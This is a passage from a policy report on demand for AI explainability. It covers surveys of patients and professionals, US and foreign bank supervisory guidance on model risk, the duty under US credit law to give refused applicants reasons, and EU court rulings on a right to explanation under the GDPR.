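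A later experiment found a much weaker contrast. Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, asked 468 people to choose a system on behalf of an organisation. The options were 75% accuracy with full transparency, 85% with partial transparency and 95% with none. About a third of the participants chose each option, so about a third accepted a 25% error rate instead of 5% to get full transparency. The odds of leaning towards accuracy were about 1.9 times as high for diagnosing an eye disease as for hiring or lending. Telling participants that they would have to justify their choice did not reliably make them prefer transparency, which is surprising if accountability makes organisations want explanations.

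Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, surveyed 13,806 patients in 43 countries in 2023. Unlike the jurors, most patients who answered the question (70%) preferred an AI with "a high degree of accuracy" and a comprehensible decision path over one with higher accuracy and an incomprehensible path. The share ranged from 63% in Asia to 81% in South America.

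The wording of the questions probably accounts for much of the difference. The patients' explainable option was already highly accurate, and nobody told them how many diagnoses it would miss. The jurors' fully explainable option was worse than a human expert. The jurors also had days to think, while the patients filled in a questionnaire at the hospital. These results suggest that patients will give up a little accuracy for an explanation if the system remains good, but that few would accept a system worse than their doctor.

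Choice experiments can measure such trade-offs more finely. Researchers show people imaginary services that differ in features such as accuracy, price and waiting time, and infer from their choices how much each feature matters. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 such studies, covering 30 uses of AI. Effectiveness mattered most in 17 of the 30 uses. Explainability mattered most in one study, from South Africa, and least in another, from China.

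But only 11 of the 27 studies included explainability among the features at all. The usual measure of importance also depends on the options that researchers choose to offer:

importance of a feature = (value of its best level − value of its worst level) / (sum of these differences for all features)

One study varied accuracy from 60% to 100% but the time needed for a diagnosis only from 0 to 30 minutes, so accuracy was bound to look important in comparison. An experiment that offered a small gain in accuracy and a large improvement in explanations might reverse the usual ranking of accuracy above explanations. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a survey of dermatology patients in which explainability carried 26.6% of the weight and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%. About 42% of those patients said they would not rely on an AI if neither they nor their doctor could trace how it reached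 its decisions.

### Other things that people ask for

In national polls, people strongly support safeguards that don't require an explanation. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than humans at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, and 81% wanted both AI and a human. A radiologist can read the scan herself without knowing how the tool works. Of the patients Busch and colleagues surveyed, 73% wanted doctors and AI to diagnose together, with the doctor making the final decision.

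In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center, at least eight in ten US adults wanted healthcare providers to disclose when AI analyses scans or diagnoses conditions. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), 72% of UK residents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. In research by Nesta, a British innovation charity, the public's biggest concerns about AI were accuracy problems (45%) and data privacy (43%).

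Officials may care more about transparency than the people they serve do. *Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports experiments about child protection services with 842 senior Finnish administrators and 3,245 citizens. Transparency made automated decisions seem more legitimate to both groups, and so did leaving some discretion to a human. Both effects were larger among the administrators.

### What people do with explanations

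People's behaviour is better evidence than their opinions, though it can be harder to interpret. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024) found that Dutch citizens trusted a police system more, and acted on that trust, when it came with an explanation of any kind. They may have been responding to the effort the police made, in which case an unfaithful explanation would have satisfied them just as well.

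Users also ignore many of the explanations they get. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants recorded their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, and how closely they then looked at the explanation depended on how surprising the suggestion was. A rejected loan applicant may badly want to know why, while an approved one has little reason to ask. A company that counts how often customers open explanations could therefore conclude that hardly anyone needs them, even though a few customers need them very much.

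Some people deliberately avoid explanations. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acting as loan officers used an AI's default predictions to decide on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. When an explanation showed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations.

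This avoidance faded when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics. Participants apparently avoided explanations only because they preferred not to learn that they were profiting from discrimination. A bank that earns money from repayment has the same incentive, so we can't count on lenders to demand the explanations that would protect borrowers. In a separate experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these would have improved their decisions, so weak demand doesn't prove that explanations are useless.

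### What clinicians and engineers need

A professional who has to answer for a decision has more reason to want an explanation, but may not know in advance what kind. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it developed a system to estimate an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The developers assumed that clinicians would want to know how the model worked. When the developers asked them, the clinicians couldn't say what they needed, even with mock-ups in front of them.

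The team showed three clinicians the model's predictions with no explanation and waited for questions. For the first infant, the model predicted a 1% risk, and the clinicians agreed and asked nothing. The second prediction was also 1%, but this time the clinicians were slightly worried, and one of them asked to see what the model had detected in the video.

The developers then watched the clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying a ten-second clip. This gave the developers the idea of a graph showing the model's predicted risk for each five seconds of the video, so that clinicians could replay the worrying parts and judge for themselves. With the third infant, the graph rose near the end of the video. The clinicians watched that part again and noticed a clenched fist, which they thought was usually a coincidence without other signs.

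The clinicians came to rely on this graph as their explanation. It shows where in the video the model predicts a higher risk, but not which movements led to the prediction or how the model calculated the risk. "It is not XAI [explainable AI] that has convinced our clinicians," the team's software developer said. The developers realised that they had wanted to understand the model themselves and had assumed that the clinicians did too.

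The model and the clinicians had a real disagreement about the eighth infant, whose risk the model put at 76% and the clinicians considered low. The clinicians watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, which went poorly. They still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to monitor the infant more closely. The study included only nine infants, and the clinicians saw the predictions only after deciding on treatment, so it doesn't show whether the graph leads to better care. The clinicians could also use the graph because they knew what to look for in the video, whereas a loan officer has no comparable recording to check a predicted default against.

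Other professionals do prefer more explanation. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), eight specialists used AI to help mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. They rated their enjoyment at 9.0 with a transparent system and 7.0 with a black box. Six preferred a medium level of detail in the explanations, two wanted more, and none wanted brief ones.

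Engineers have to turn such wishes into something they can build and test. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) asked eight practitioners at Daimler Truck to write explainability requirements for a driver-assistance feature. The participants had no shared idea of what an explanation was. In brainstorming sessions they drifted towards performance and safety, which are more familiar and easier to measure. When they tried to check the finished requirements, they often ended up discussing whether the wording was clear rather than whether an explanation would help anyone. They also struggled to interpret the legal terms, and had no lawyer with them. These are early findings from one company, but they suggest how a sincere demand for explainability can be lost while engineers are still writing the requirements.

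### What buyers insist on

For *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), Evite, Svetlova and Bucur interviewed 20 finance professionals, most of them in Europe, and asked them to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, speed and cost. The interviewees generally treated accuracy and compliance as requirements for any system. Ease of understanding affected whether staff would trust and use a system. Budgets and response times limited what was practical, and one interviewee said that nobody would use a model that took an hour to answer.

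Some of the demand for explainability was presented as demand for "compliance". A consultant who certifies AI systems said that without explainability "you would just not get the approval". An interviewee in a market with weaker regulation said regulators there didn't really ask how the model worked. Buyers may therefore want explanations mainly because they expect a regulator to want them.

One Asian bank adopted an opaque credit model that used unusual data such as app logins and cash-machine use. The business team could not understand the modeller's charts of Shapley values, so the modeller had to translate them by hand into simple descriptions of how each factor affected the score. After the bank adopted the model, its credit card base grew by 40%. The bank wanted an explanation its staff could follow but did not require the model itself to be interpretable.

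Some of the interviewees came from the researchers' own network, and their stated priorities are less reliable evidence of demand than their firms' purchases. A contract that makes payment depend on a faithful explanation would be much better evidence. Investment in companies that sell interpretability tools is weaker evidence, because it reflects what investors expect customers to want.

Consumers have shown little reluctance to use opaque AI. Hundreds of millions of people use language models that come with no explanation of how they work internally. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of US adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Yet the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that only 24.5% of Americans consider generative AI transparent in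 how its output is produced. If both figures apply to the same population, at least 47% of adults have used AI without considering it transparent.

People's use of chatbots is weak evidence about what they want from AI in medicine, lending or the courts. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve a letter can read the result and throw it away. Nobody sells an equally capable chatbot whose workings people understand, so her choice also doesn't show what she would give up to have one. The Rutgers University survey found that Americans are far less comfortable with AI when it makes decisions about them.

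Demand for interpretability is most likely to work when it comes from regulated firms that need someone's approval or from professionals who can ignore a system they don't trust, but even they often settle for an explanation of the output. Patients and loan applicants may want explanations just as much, but they seldom choose the model. A borrower who is turned down can try another bank, but she usually won't know whether its model is easier to explain, so she depends on the law to find out why she was refused.

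## What bank supervisors and credit law require

Supervisors expect a US bank that uses a machine-learning model to decide on loans to manage the risk that the model is wrong, and credit law requires the bank to tell refused applicants why. People who say that regulators won't accept opaque models often cite one or the other. The supervisors loosened their guidance considerably in April 2026. The duty to give reasons is still in force, but a lender can meet it with a short list of factors.

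### Validation under the 2011 guidance

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk management. Bankers know it by the Federal Reserve's reference number, SR 11-7. It divided validation into three activities, which for a mortgage model would look something like this:

- Evaluating conceptual soundness. The validator asks why the developers chose this method and these inputs, and whether their assumptions suit the borrowers the bank now has.
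- Ongoing monitoring. Once the bank is using the model, she checks that it still works as house prices and customers change. She also compares its results with those of other models, a check known as benchmarking.
- Outcomes analysis. She compares the defaults the model predicted with the defaults that occurred.

Opacity makes her job harder mainly when she evaluates conceptual soundness. If the model wrongly predicts less risk as the interest rate rises from 4% to 5%, she may not notice unless she happens to test those rates, just as a hospital could have missed the asthma pattern.

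The guidance also called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depends on their incentives, competence and influence. For example, a validator has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on the model's launch, and no influence if the lending department can overrule them. These requirements apply to the bank's staff rather than the model, but even a competent validator will struggle to criticise assumptions that nobody can state.

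SR 11-7 did not mention explainability. The closest it came was to call for documentation detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates. Read literally, that is a demand for interpretability. But the guidance made allowances for models bought from other companies, which may keep the workings secret. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that a bank could then rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and watching the output. So in 2011 US supervisors already accepted tests in place of understanding, at least where a bank could not find out how a model worked.

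The OCC became more explicit in its August 2021 handbook for examiners. It defined explainability as the extent to which bank personnel reasonably understand an AI's decision processes and outcomes. Where a model's conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate, the OCC required a check on whether the model was explainable enough for its particular use. Examiners were also to assess whether a bank considered explainability when rating the risk of its models. The OCC thus formally demanded explainability but did not specify how much.

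### What changed on 17 April 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2 and issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), replaced SR 11-7. It mentions interpretability once, in the passage on conceptual soundness. There the agencies write that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may be important for some models, while for others different assessments, "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models", may be more practical.

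The agencies don't define "interpretability measures", so the phrase could cover attribution methods, which don't look at a model's inner workings. The alternative they offer, benchmarking, involves no explanation. Under SR 26-2, a validator could compare an opaque mortgage model with a scorecard, find that they refuse nearly the same people, and stop there. That result would be reassuring about the opaque model but wouldn't show her how it works.

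The agencies have also dropped their request for documentation that an outsider can follow. They now recommend adequate documentation because it helps a bank keep operating, track recommendations and repair models. They accept that an urgent business need may lead a bank to use a model before validating it, but say the bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations and perhaps restrict its use.

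The principle of effective challenge is almost unchanged. It still requires experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to bring about changes. The agencies also still treat complexity as a source of risk, so a bank that follows the guidance will examine an important and complicated model more thoroughly than a simple one. This gives the bank a reason to prefer simple models, which take less work to validate.

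The most quoted sentence in SR 26-2 says that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". It changed little in law, though it looks like a dramatic retreat. Its footnote cites 2021 rules in which the agencies had already said that examiners would not criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance. The footnote also says that supervisors may still act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. They could therefore act against a bank that lost heavily on a model whose limits its staff did not understand. They would be acting because of the danger to the bank, so a bank whose equally opaque model performed well would face little risk of such action.

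The scope of the guidance has narrowed as well. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They exclude generative AI and AI agents because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's own risk management practices are supposed to determine the controls for these systems. Validators therefore get the least help from this guidance with the models that are hardest to explain.

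The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, rescinded the handbook booklet that had discussed explainability and the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The bulletin also announces that the agencies plan to ask the public for information "in the near future" about model risk, particularly banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The agencies do not appear to have published that request by early December 2026.

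Some politicians want to reverse the regulators' looser approach. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that the federal banking agencies spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance, while state attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. That request was mainly about cyber risk, so even critics of the looser approach are not necessarily asking for explanations.

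### What examiners now ask about

On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), which announced a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use AI in ordinary business, including credit decisions. (The US government recently began calling AI "super intelligence".) The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out.

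The OCC (2026) suggests that banks might classify risks by the possible consequences of a system's failure, how much it does on its own and how closely people oversee it, "rather than the technical sophistication" of the system. By this standard, a simple program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. The standard makes sense for a payment agent, whose worst failures are easy to imagine, but is less useful for a system that refuses mortgages, where the harm may lie in a reason for refusal that nobody has noticed.

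The OCC's supervisory framework lists explainability as one of nine factors that a bank may weigh in its risk assessment, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Other factors include whether the bank can reverse a decision and how sensitive the data are. The OCC acknowledges that opacity may make it harder for a bank to explain an outcome. The framework isn't enforceable, but the OCC says the technology doesn't change the bank's legal obligations.

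Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, complained that the OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to address the risk of AI turning down creditworthy people without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). It wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. US lenders must already give refused applicants a statement of reasons, whether or not they used AI. The complaint is therefore stronger if it is about checking those reasons, since an examiner who has no instructions to test them may well take the bank's word.

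Better Markets also objected that the framework omits the principle that a bank's directors and senior managers are ultimately responsible for its risks. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, boards and managers "may" name accountable executives, and banks "may" consider explainability. Because the framework requires neither, it offers little support for the view that regulators insist on accountability instead of explanation.

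Examiners can still influence banks by asking questions. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that regulators had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people who said banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI's risks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, now have a set of questions, document requests and risk tiers from their umbrella group.

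A bank that expects difficult questions from examiners may choose a model it can explain, even if no rule requires it to. This pressure is real but hard to measure, because examinations are confidential. Examiners who ask about AI may be concerned with hackers or with many banks depending on the same supplier, rather than with interpretability.

### What supervisors elsewhere ask for

Supervisors in other countries mention explainability more often than the US agencies now do, but most also give banks a way to use models that lack it.

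Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. The guideline expressly covers AI and applies to insurers as well as banks. In the 2023 draft, the office expected validators to ensure that the relevant people could understand a model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, who reviewed the draft, also cite the office as saying that it should be possible to explain how an AI model arrived at an outcome. They warn that deep learning models may fail this requirement if supervisors read it strictly. A strict reading seems unlikely, because the office said in a separate paper with the Global Risk Institute that the right level of explainability depends on what needs explaining, who will hear the explanation, and how important and complex the model is.

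In its May 2023 principles, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority treats a lack of explainability as one factor that makes a model complex. A complex model gets a higher risk rating, which brings more frequent and more intensive checks. British banks can still use opaque models, but the extra checks take time and money. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it ironic that such rules make explainability matter most for the models that lack it.

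Switzerland's supervisor, FINMA, says it examined explainability in greater depth when a firm had to justify its decisions to others, such as clients, investors, employees, auditors or FINMA itself. It wanted to know what drove a system's results and how the system behaved under different conditions, so that it could judge whether the results were plausible and robust. A firm can learn both by running the model on many different inputs, so the explainability FINMA asked for seems not to have required interpretability.

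The strictest rule, from the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates, bars firms from considering a model they have bought fit for purpose unless they fully understand it. Read literally, this would rule out nearly every commercial language model. Japan's Financial Services Agency is much more lenient, conceding that firms may have to validate a bought model using the best information they can get.

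Insurance supervisors have given the most thought to what to do when an explanation falls short. In July 2025 the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, whose members oversee insurers around the world, published a paper advising supervisors to require meaningful explanations of the outcomes of insurers' AI systems, especially where these affect customers or solvency. The paper gives several options. An insurer could use only simple models, use a complex model only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional one, or deploy a complex model with an explanation tool such as Shapley values, as long as everyone recognises the tool's limits. If the risks are high or the tool isn't good enough, the insurer could consider a simpler model.

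The association seems to prefer models that people can understand, but for highly complex systems that can't reach the desired level of explainability, it recommends documented guardrails and human oversight. An insurer determined to use an opaque model can go straight to these measures, and a supervisor following the paper would have to argue about whether the guardrails are adequate.

### Accepting less explanation in return for safeguards

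Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compared six guidance documents from five countries, including SR 11-7, the OCC handbook and the British principles. They found that only a couple mentioned explainability explicitly and that the others implied it through more general requirements. A board can't understand a model's limitations, and a validator can't judge whether its design is sound, if nobody can say anything about why it produces its results.

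This interpretation is reasonable and has a long history. In 2001, when the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, first considered letting them calculate their own capital requirements, it warned against a black box "not well understood by bank personnel". But an implied requirement is easy to meet on paper. A validator can write that she reviewed the design, and an examiner who reads her report has no definition of explainability to check it against. The rescinded handbook was one of the few documents that defined the term.

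Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that a supervisor is unlikely to trust an AI model whose results nobody can understand, but they also think that overly strict demands could stop banks from using models that manage risk better. Many supervisors probably face the same tension. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would start by making developers justify a complex model by showing how much it improves on a simpler one in a variety of scenarios. Rudin makes a similar proposal, that companies should report how well readable models do on the same task.

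They would consider a waiver only if the complex model performed "unambiguously and significantly better" and its explainability fell only somewhat short of the standard. In return, the bank would accept safeguards. Outsiders might repeatedly test whether the model gives stable results, staff would monitor its outputs, and automatic circuit breakers would halt it in extreme conditions. For uses that could seriously hurt customers or the bank, the bank would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly.

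For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, they suggest a different bargain, based on what the Basel rules call an output floor. Applied to a single loan book for simplicity, the floor works like this:

required capital = the larger of (the model's figure) and (floor × the standard method's figure)

Suppose the standard method gives £100 million and the bank's model gives £60 million. Under the current floor of 72.5%, the bank needs £72.5 million and saves £27.5 million by using the model. If supervisors set a floor of 85% for models that are hard to explain, the bank would need £85 million and save only £15 million. The supervisor would in effect be charging the bank £12.5 million in extra capital for the model's opacity. (The 85% is only an illustration. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a stricter floor without giving a number.)

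The capital proposal is easy to apply because it doesn't require anyone to measure an explanation. The waiver is harder to apply because a supervisor would have to decide whether a model's explainability fell slightly or badly short, and according to the same paper, there are no generally accepted measures of whether an explanation is correct or complete. The supervisor would probably base the decision on performance and safeguards, which can be measured, and not on explainability.

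These are suggestions in a policy paper, and no supervisor has to adopt them. But supervisors have already begun to accept machine learning in one of the most closely regulated uses in finance. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used it to calculate regulatory capital for credit risk, where European rules require results to be "plausible and intuitive". This case doesn't show how opaque a model supervisors would accept.

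### What a refused applicant must be told

Credit law gives applicants stronger rights than supervisory guidance does. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop discrimination in lending, and since 1976 the Act has entitled people who are refused credit to a statement of the reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses credit, the adverse action notice must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. A lender that breaks the law may have to pay damages, including punitive damages of up to $10,000 to an individual.

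The notice must give the applicant the principal reasons for the decision, and these must be factors that the lender actually considered or scored. It isn't enough to say that she failed to meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach the required score. If the lender refused her automatically because of one fact, such as a past bankruptcy, it must disclose that fact.

But the official commentary on Regulation B limits the duty. It advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and it allows the lender to name a factor without describing how or why it counted against her. For example, a US lender can list "length of residence" without saying that the applicant hasn't lived at her address for long enough or explaining how its model uses the information. The EU's highest court has asked more of firms that score people's credit.

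The notice requirement is therefore a modest demand for explainability. Lenders need to understand the model's inner workings only if they can't name the right factors otherwise.

The source of the data can also affect what an applicant learns. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can act as proxies for unfair lending. It adds that an applicant refused after a lender reviews her rental history has different rights depending on how the lender got the record. If it came from a credit reporting agency, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lets her obtain a copy and dispute mistakes. If the record is wrong, this may help her more than an account of how the model weighed it.

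### One readable model, two main reasons

The notice has to name the principal reasons, but "principal" is less definite than it sounds, even when everyone can read the model. Take a lender that calculates risk as

risk score = 2 × (card use, in tens of percent) + 3 × (number of recent inquiries)

Card use is the share of an applicant's credit card limits that she has borrowed, and an inquiry is a check on her credit file after she applies for a loan or card. If the lender approves only scores up to 16, it refuses an applicant who uses 80% of her limits and has four recent inquiries, because her score is 2 × 8 + 3 × 4 = 28.

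To find the main reason, the lender has to compare her with other applicants. The average applicant uses 30% of their credit limits and has three inquiries. Those who barely passed use 60% on average and have one inquiry. Both groups average 15 points, so the lender has to explain a 13-point difference whichever group it chooses.

| | Card use | Recent inquiries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's score | 2 × 8 = 16 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 28 |
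| Excess over all applicants (3 and 3) | 2 × (8 − 3) = 10 | 3 × (4 − 3) = 3 | 13 |
| Excess over those who barely passed (6 and 1) | 2 × (8 − 6) = 4 | 3 × (4 − 1) = 9 | 13 |

The main reason for refusing the applicant depends on whom she is compared with. It is her card use if the comparison is with all applicants, and her inquiries if it is with those who barely passed. Both calculations are correct, and for a model that just adds up its inputs, the resulting figures are also the Shapley values.

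Under the commentary on Regulation B, lenders may use either comparison. One method finds the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short of people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average of all applicants. (In the commentary, a high score is good, so the signs are reversed.) Lenders may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results to either one.

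If the model used only two factors, the lender would probably list both, and the applicant would lose little. But when a model uses thirty factors and the notice has room for four, the choice of comparison group can determine which reasons she sees. A lender could even choose the method that gives the least embarrassing reasons, and every notice would still describe factors that the model had actually scored.

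She also can't learn from either calculation how to get approved. If she cut her card use to 30%, the average applicant's level, she would score 18. If she waited until she had only one recent inquiry, like those who barely passed, she would score 19. The lender would refuse her either way. She could get approved by cutting her card use to 50% and her inquiries to two, for a score of 2 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 16, but the law doesn't require anyone to tell her this.

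A simpler model would not solve the problem, because this one is already as simple as a credit model is likely to be. The lender can read it perfectly, and so could the applicant if she were shown it. No one has decided exactly what the notice should explain. Lawmakers could choose one comparison group, or they could require lenders to state a change that would have led to approval. Davis and colleagues found such changes for almost every applicant, so requiring lenders to state one would not necessarily force them to give up complex models.

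### Complex algorithms and the duty to give reasons

In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, said that the duty to give specific reasons still applies when lenders use complex algorithms, and that a lender can't defend itself by saying its technology is too complicated or too new to understand. Under the circular, a lender may not use a model that prevents it from giving accurate reasons. This is probably the clearest statement by any US regulator that companies may deploy a model only if they can explain its decisions.

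The Bureau said in a footnote that because post hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, a lender must be able to validate their accuracy, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. This came close to demanding interpretability, although the Bureau named no method that would pass or fail. The results of Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that a lender should be worried if it relies on SHAP to tell it how a neural network would respond to a change in income. A lender that only has to name the factors its model scored has an easier task.

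A second circular, in September 2023, dealt with the sample form that comes with Regulation B. Many lenders tick reasons from its checklist, but the Bureau said they can't rely on it if the listed reasons are too vague or are not the real ones. If an algorithm counts an applicant's profession against her, "insufficient projected income" is probably not an adequate reason. A lender that cuts someone's credit because of where she shops must give more detail than "purchasing history".

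It is unclear whether the Bureau still supports these circulars, since it withdrew dozens of guidance documents together in May 2025 and has cut back on enforcement. Circulars state how the Bureau reads the law but don't bind lenders. The Act and Regulation B require lenders to give accurate, specific reasons, and courts, other federal agencies and applicants can enforce that requirement. Without the circulars, though, a lender can more easily argue that a rough approximation of its model is accurate enough.

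### Who has enforced it

In January 2025 the CFPB published findings from its examinations of lenders that use advanced scoring models. Its examiners had found weaknesses in how some lenders produced adverse action notices, and told them to test their methods for selecting the principal reasons. This is a mild form of effective demand, because the lenders had to act. It concerned the accuracy of the explanation, so a lender could comply by improving its explanation method without changing the model.

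In July 2025, the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general about its use of AI in lending. According to the attorney general, one of Earnest's models used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and a separate rule automatically refused people because of their immigration status. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest sent some refused applicants notices that did not give accurate reasons. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models for unfair outcomes and keep better control of them.

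The alleged faults in this case were easy to understand once someone looked, such as a rule that refused everyone with a certain immigration status, though people sometimes cite it as a case about black boxes. Most of the case concerned discrimination, so we can't infer from the settlement how much the company would have paid for the inaccurate notices alone. The settlement does show that a state can enforce such duties while federal agencies are doing less.

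No lender is publicly known to have withdrawn a credit model because it could not explain the model's decisions. A few withdrawals could easily have gone unnoticed, since banks don't announce the models they abandon and examiners' criticisms are confidential. But a lender with inadequate notices has cheaper remedies than giving up a profitable model, such as changing the comparison group, rewriting the list of reasons or buying a better explanation method.

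The duty to give reasons may have had more influence on models before lenders deployed them. In 2018 the credit reporting company Equifax began to market a neural network for credit scoring that it had designed to produce reasons for adverse action notices. An ordinary network might count an extra missed payment against one applicant and in favour of another, which would make "missed payments" a baffling reason for a refusal. Equifax prevented this by restricting its network so that an increase in any one input could move the score in only one direction. Equifax had a commercial interest in calling the product compliant, but it did change the model itself, in large part because lenders needed usable reasons.

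## Laws that give people a right to an explanation

US credit law entitles refused applicants to reasons. European data protection law is broader and covers any automated decision that affects a person significantly. Lawyers argued for years about whether it entitles people to an explanation, until the EU's highest court settled the question in 2025 in a case about a €10-a-month phone contract.

### What the GDPR says

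Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A firm may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to step in, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets people subject to decisions covered by Article 22 obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved".

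Neither article mentions an explanation of a particular decision. Only Recital 71 does, and it is part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but doesn't bind anyone. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi concluded that the GDPR contains no right to explanation. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general, which a firm can do before it has decided anything, from explaining a particular decision, which it can do only afterwards. They thought Article 15 covered only the general kind, and pointed out that legislators had considered putting a right to explanation into the binding text but left it out.

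Selbst and Powles replied in the same year that information is meaningful only if people can at least use it to exercise their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation are separate. If a model always gives the same output for the same inputs, an applicant who understands how it works can put in her own details and see why it refused her.

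That is true of a scorecard. For a large neural network, a description complete enough to reproduce her result would be far too long for her to use, so this part of the reply works best for simple models, which need the least explanation. Their point about being able to contest a decision applies to any type of model, and the courts later took a similar view.

### When a score is itself a decision

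Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so firms that sell scores had been able to avoid it easily by leaving the decision to their customers. A bank refused a loan to a German woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. When she asked about it, SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined how it calculates scores in general, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

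If SCHUFA had been right, nobody would have owed her an explanation of the score, because the agency would not have counted as making a decision and the bank that made it didn't know how the score was calculated. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party such as a bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, note that the agency therefore has to comply with Article 22.

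The ruling doesn't settle how much reliance on a score is enough. In OQ's case, the German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. A lender that also looks at income, and whose employees sometimes approve people with low scores, could argue that it does not draw strongly on the scores. The CJEU sent the case back to the German court to decide whether a national exception allowed the scoring. The CJEU also did not say what "meaningful information about the logic involved" has to contain.

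### What the firm has to explain

The CJEU answered that question in the phone contract case. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit rating company, had automatically assessed her credit standing as insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was in fact good. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had broken the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information. The City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the decision, declined because it thought the company had already told her enough. She challenged the city's refusal, and the Vienna court hearing her case referred it to the CJEU.

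In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of how the automated process worked and of the result it produced. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It can't refuse on the grounds that its calculations are too complicated.

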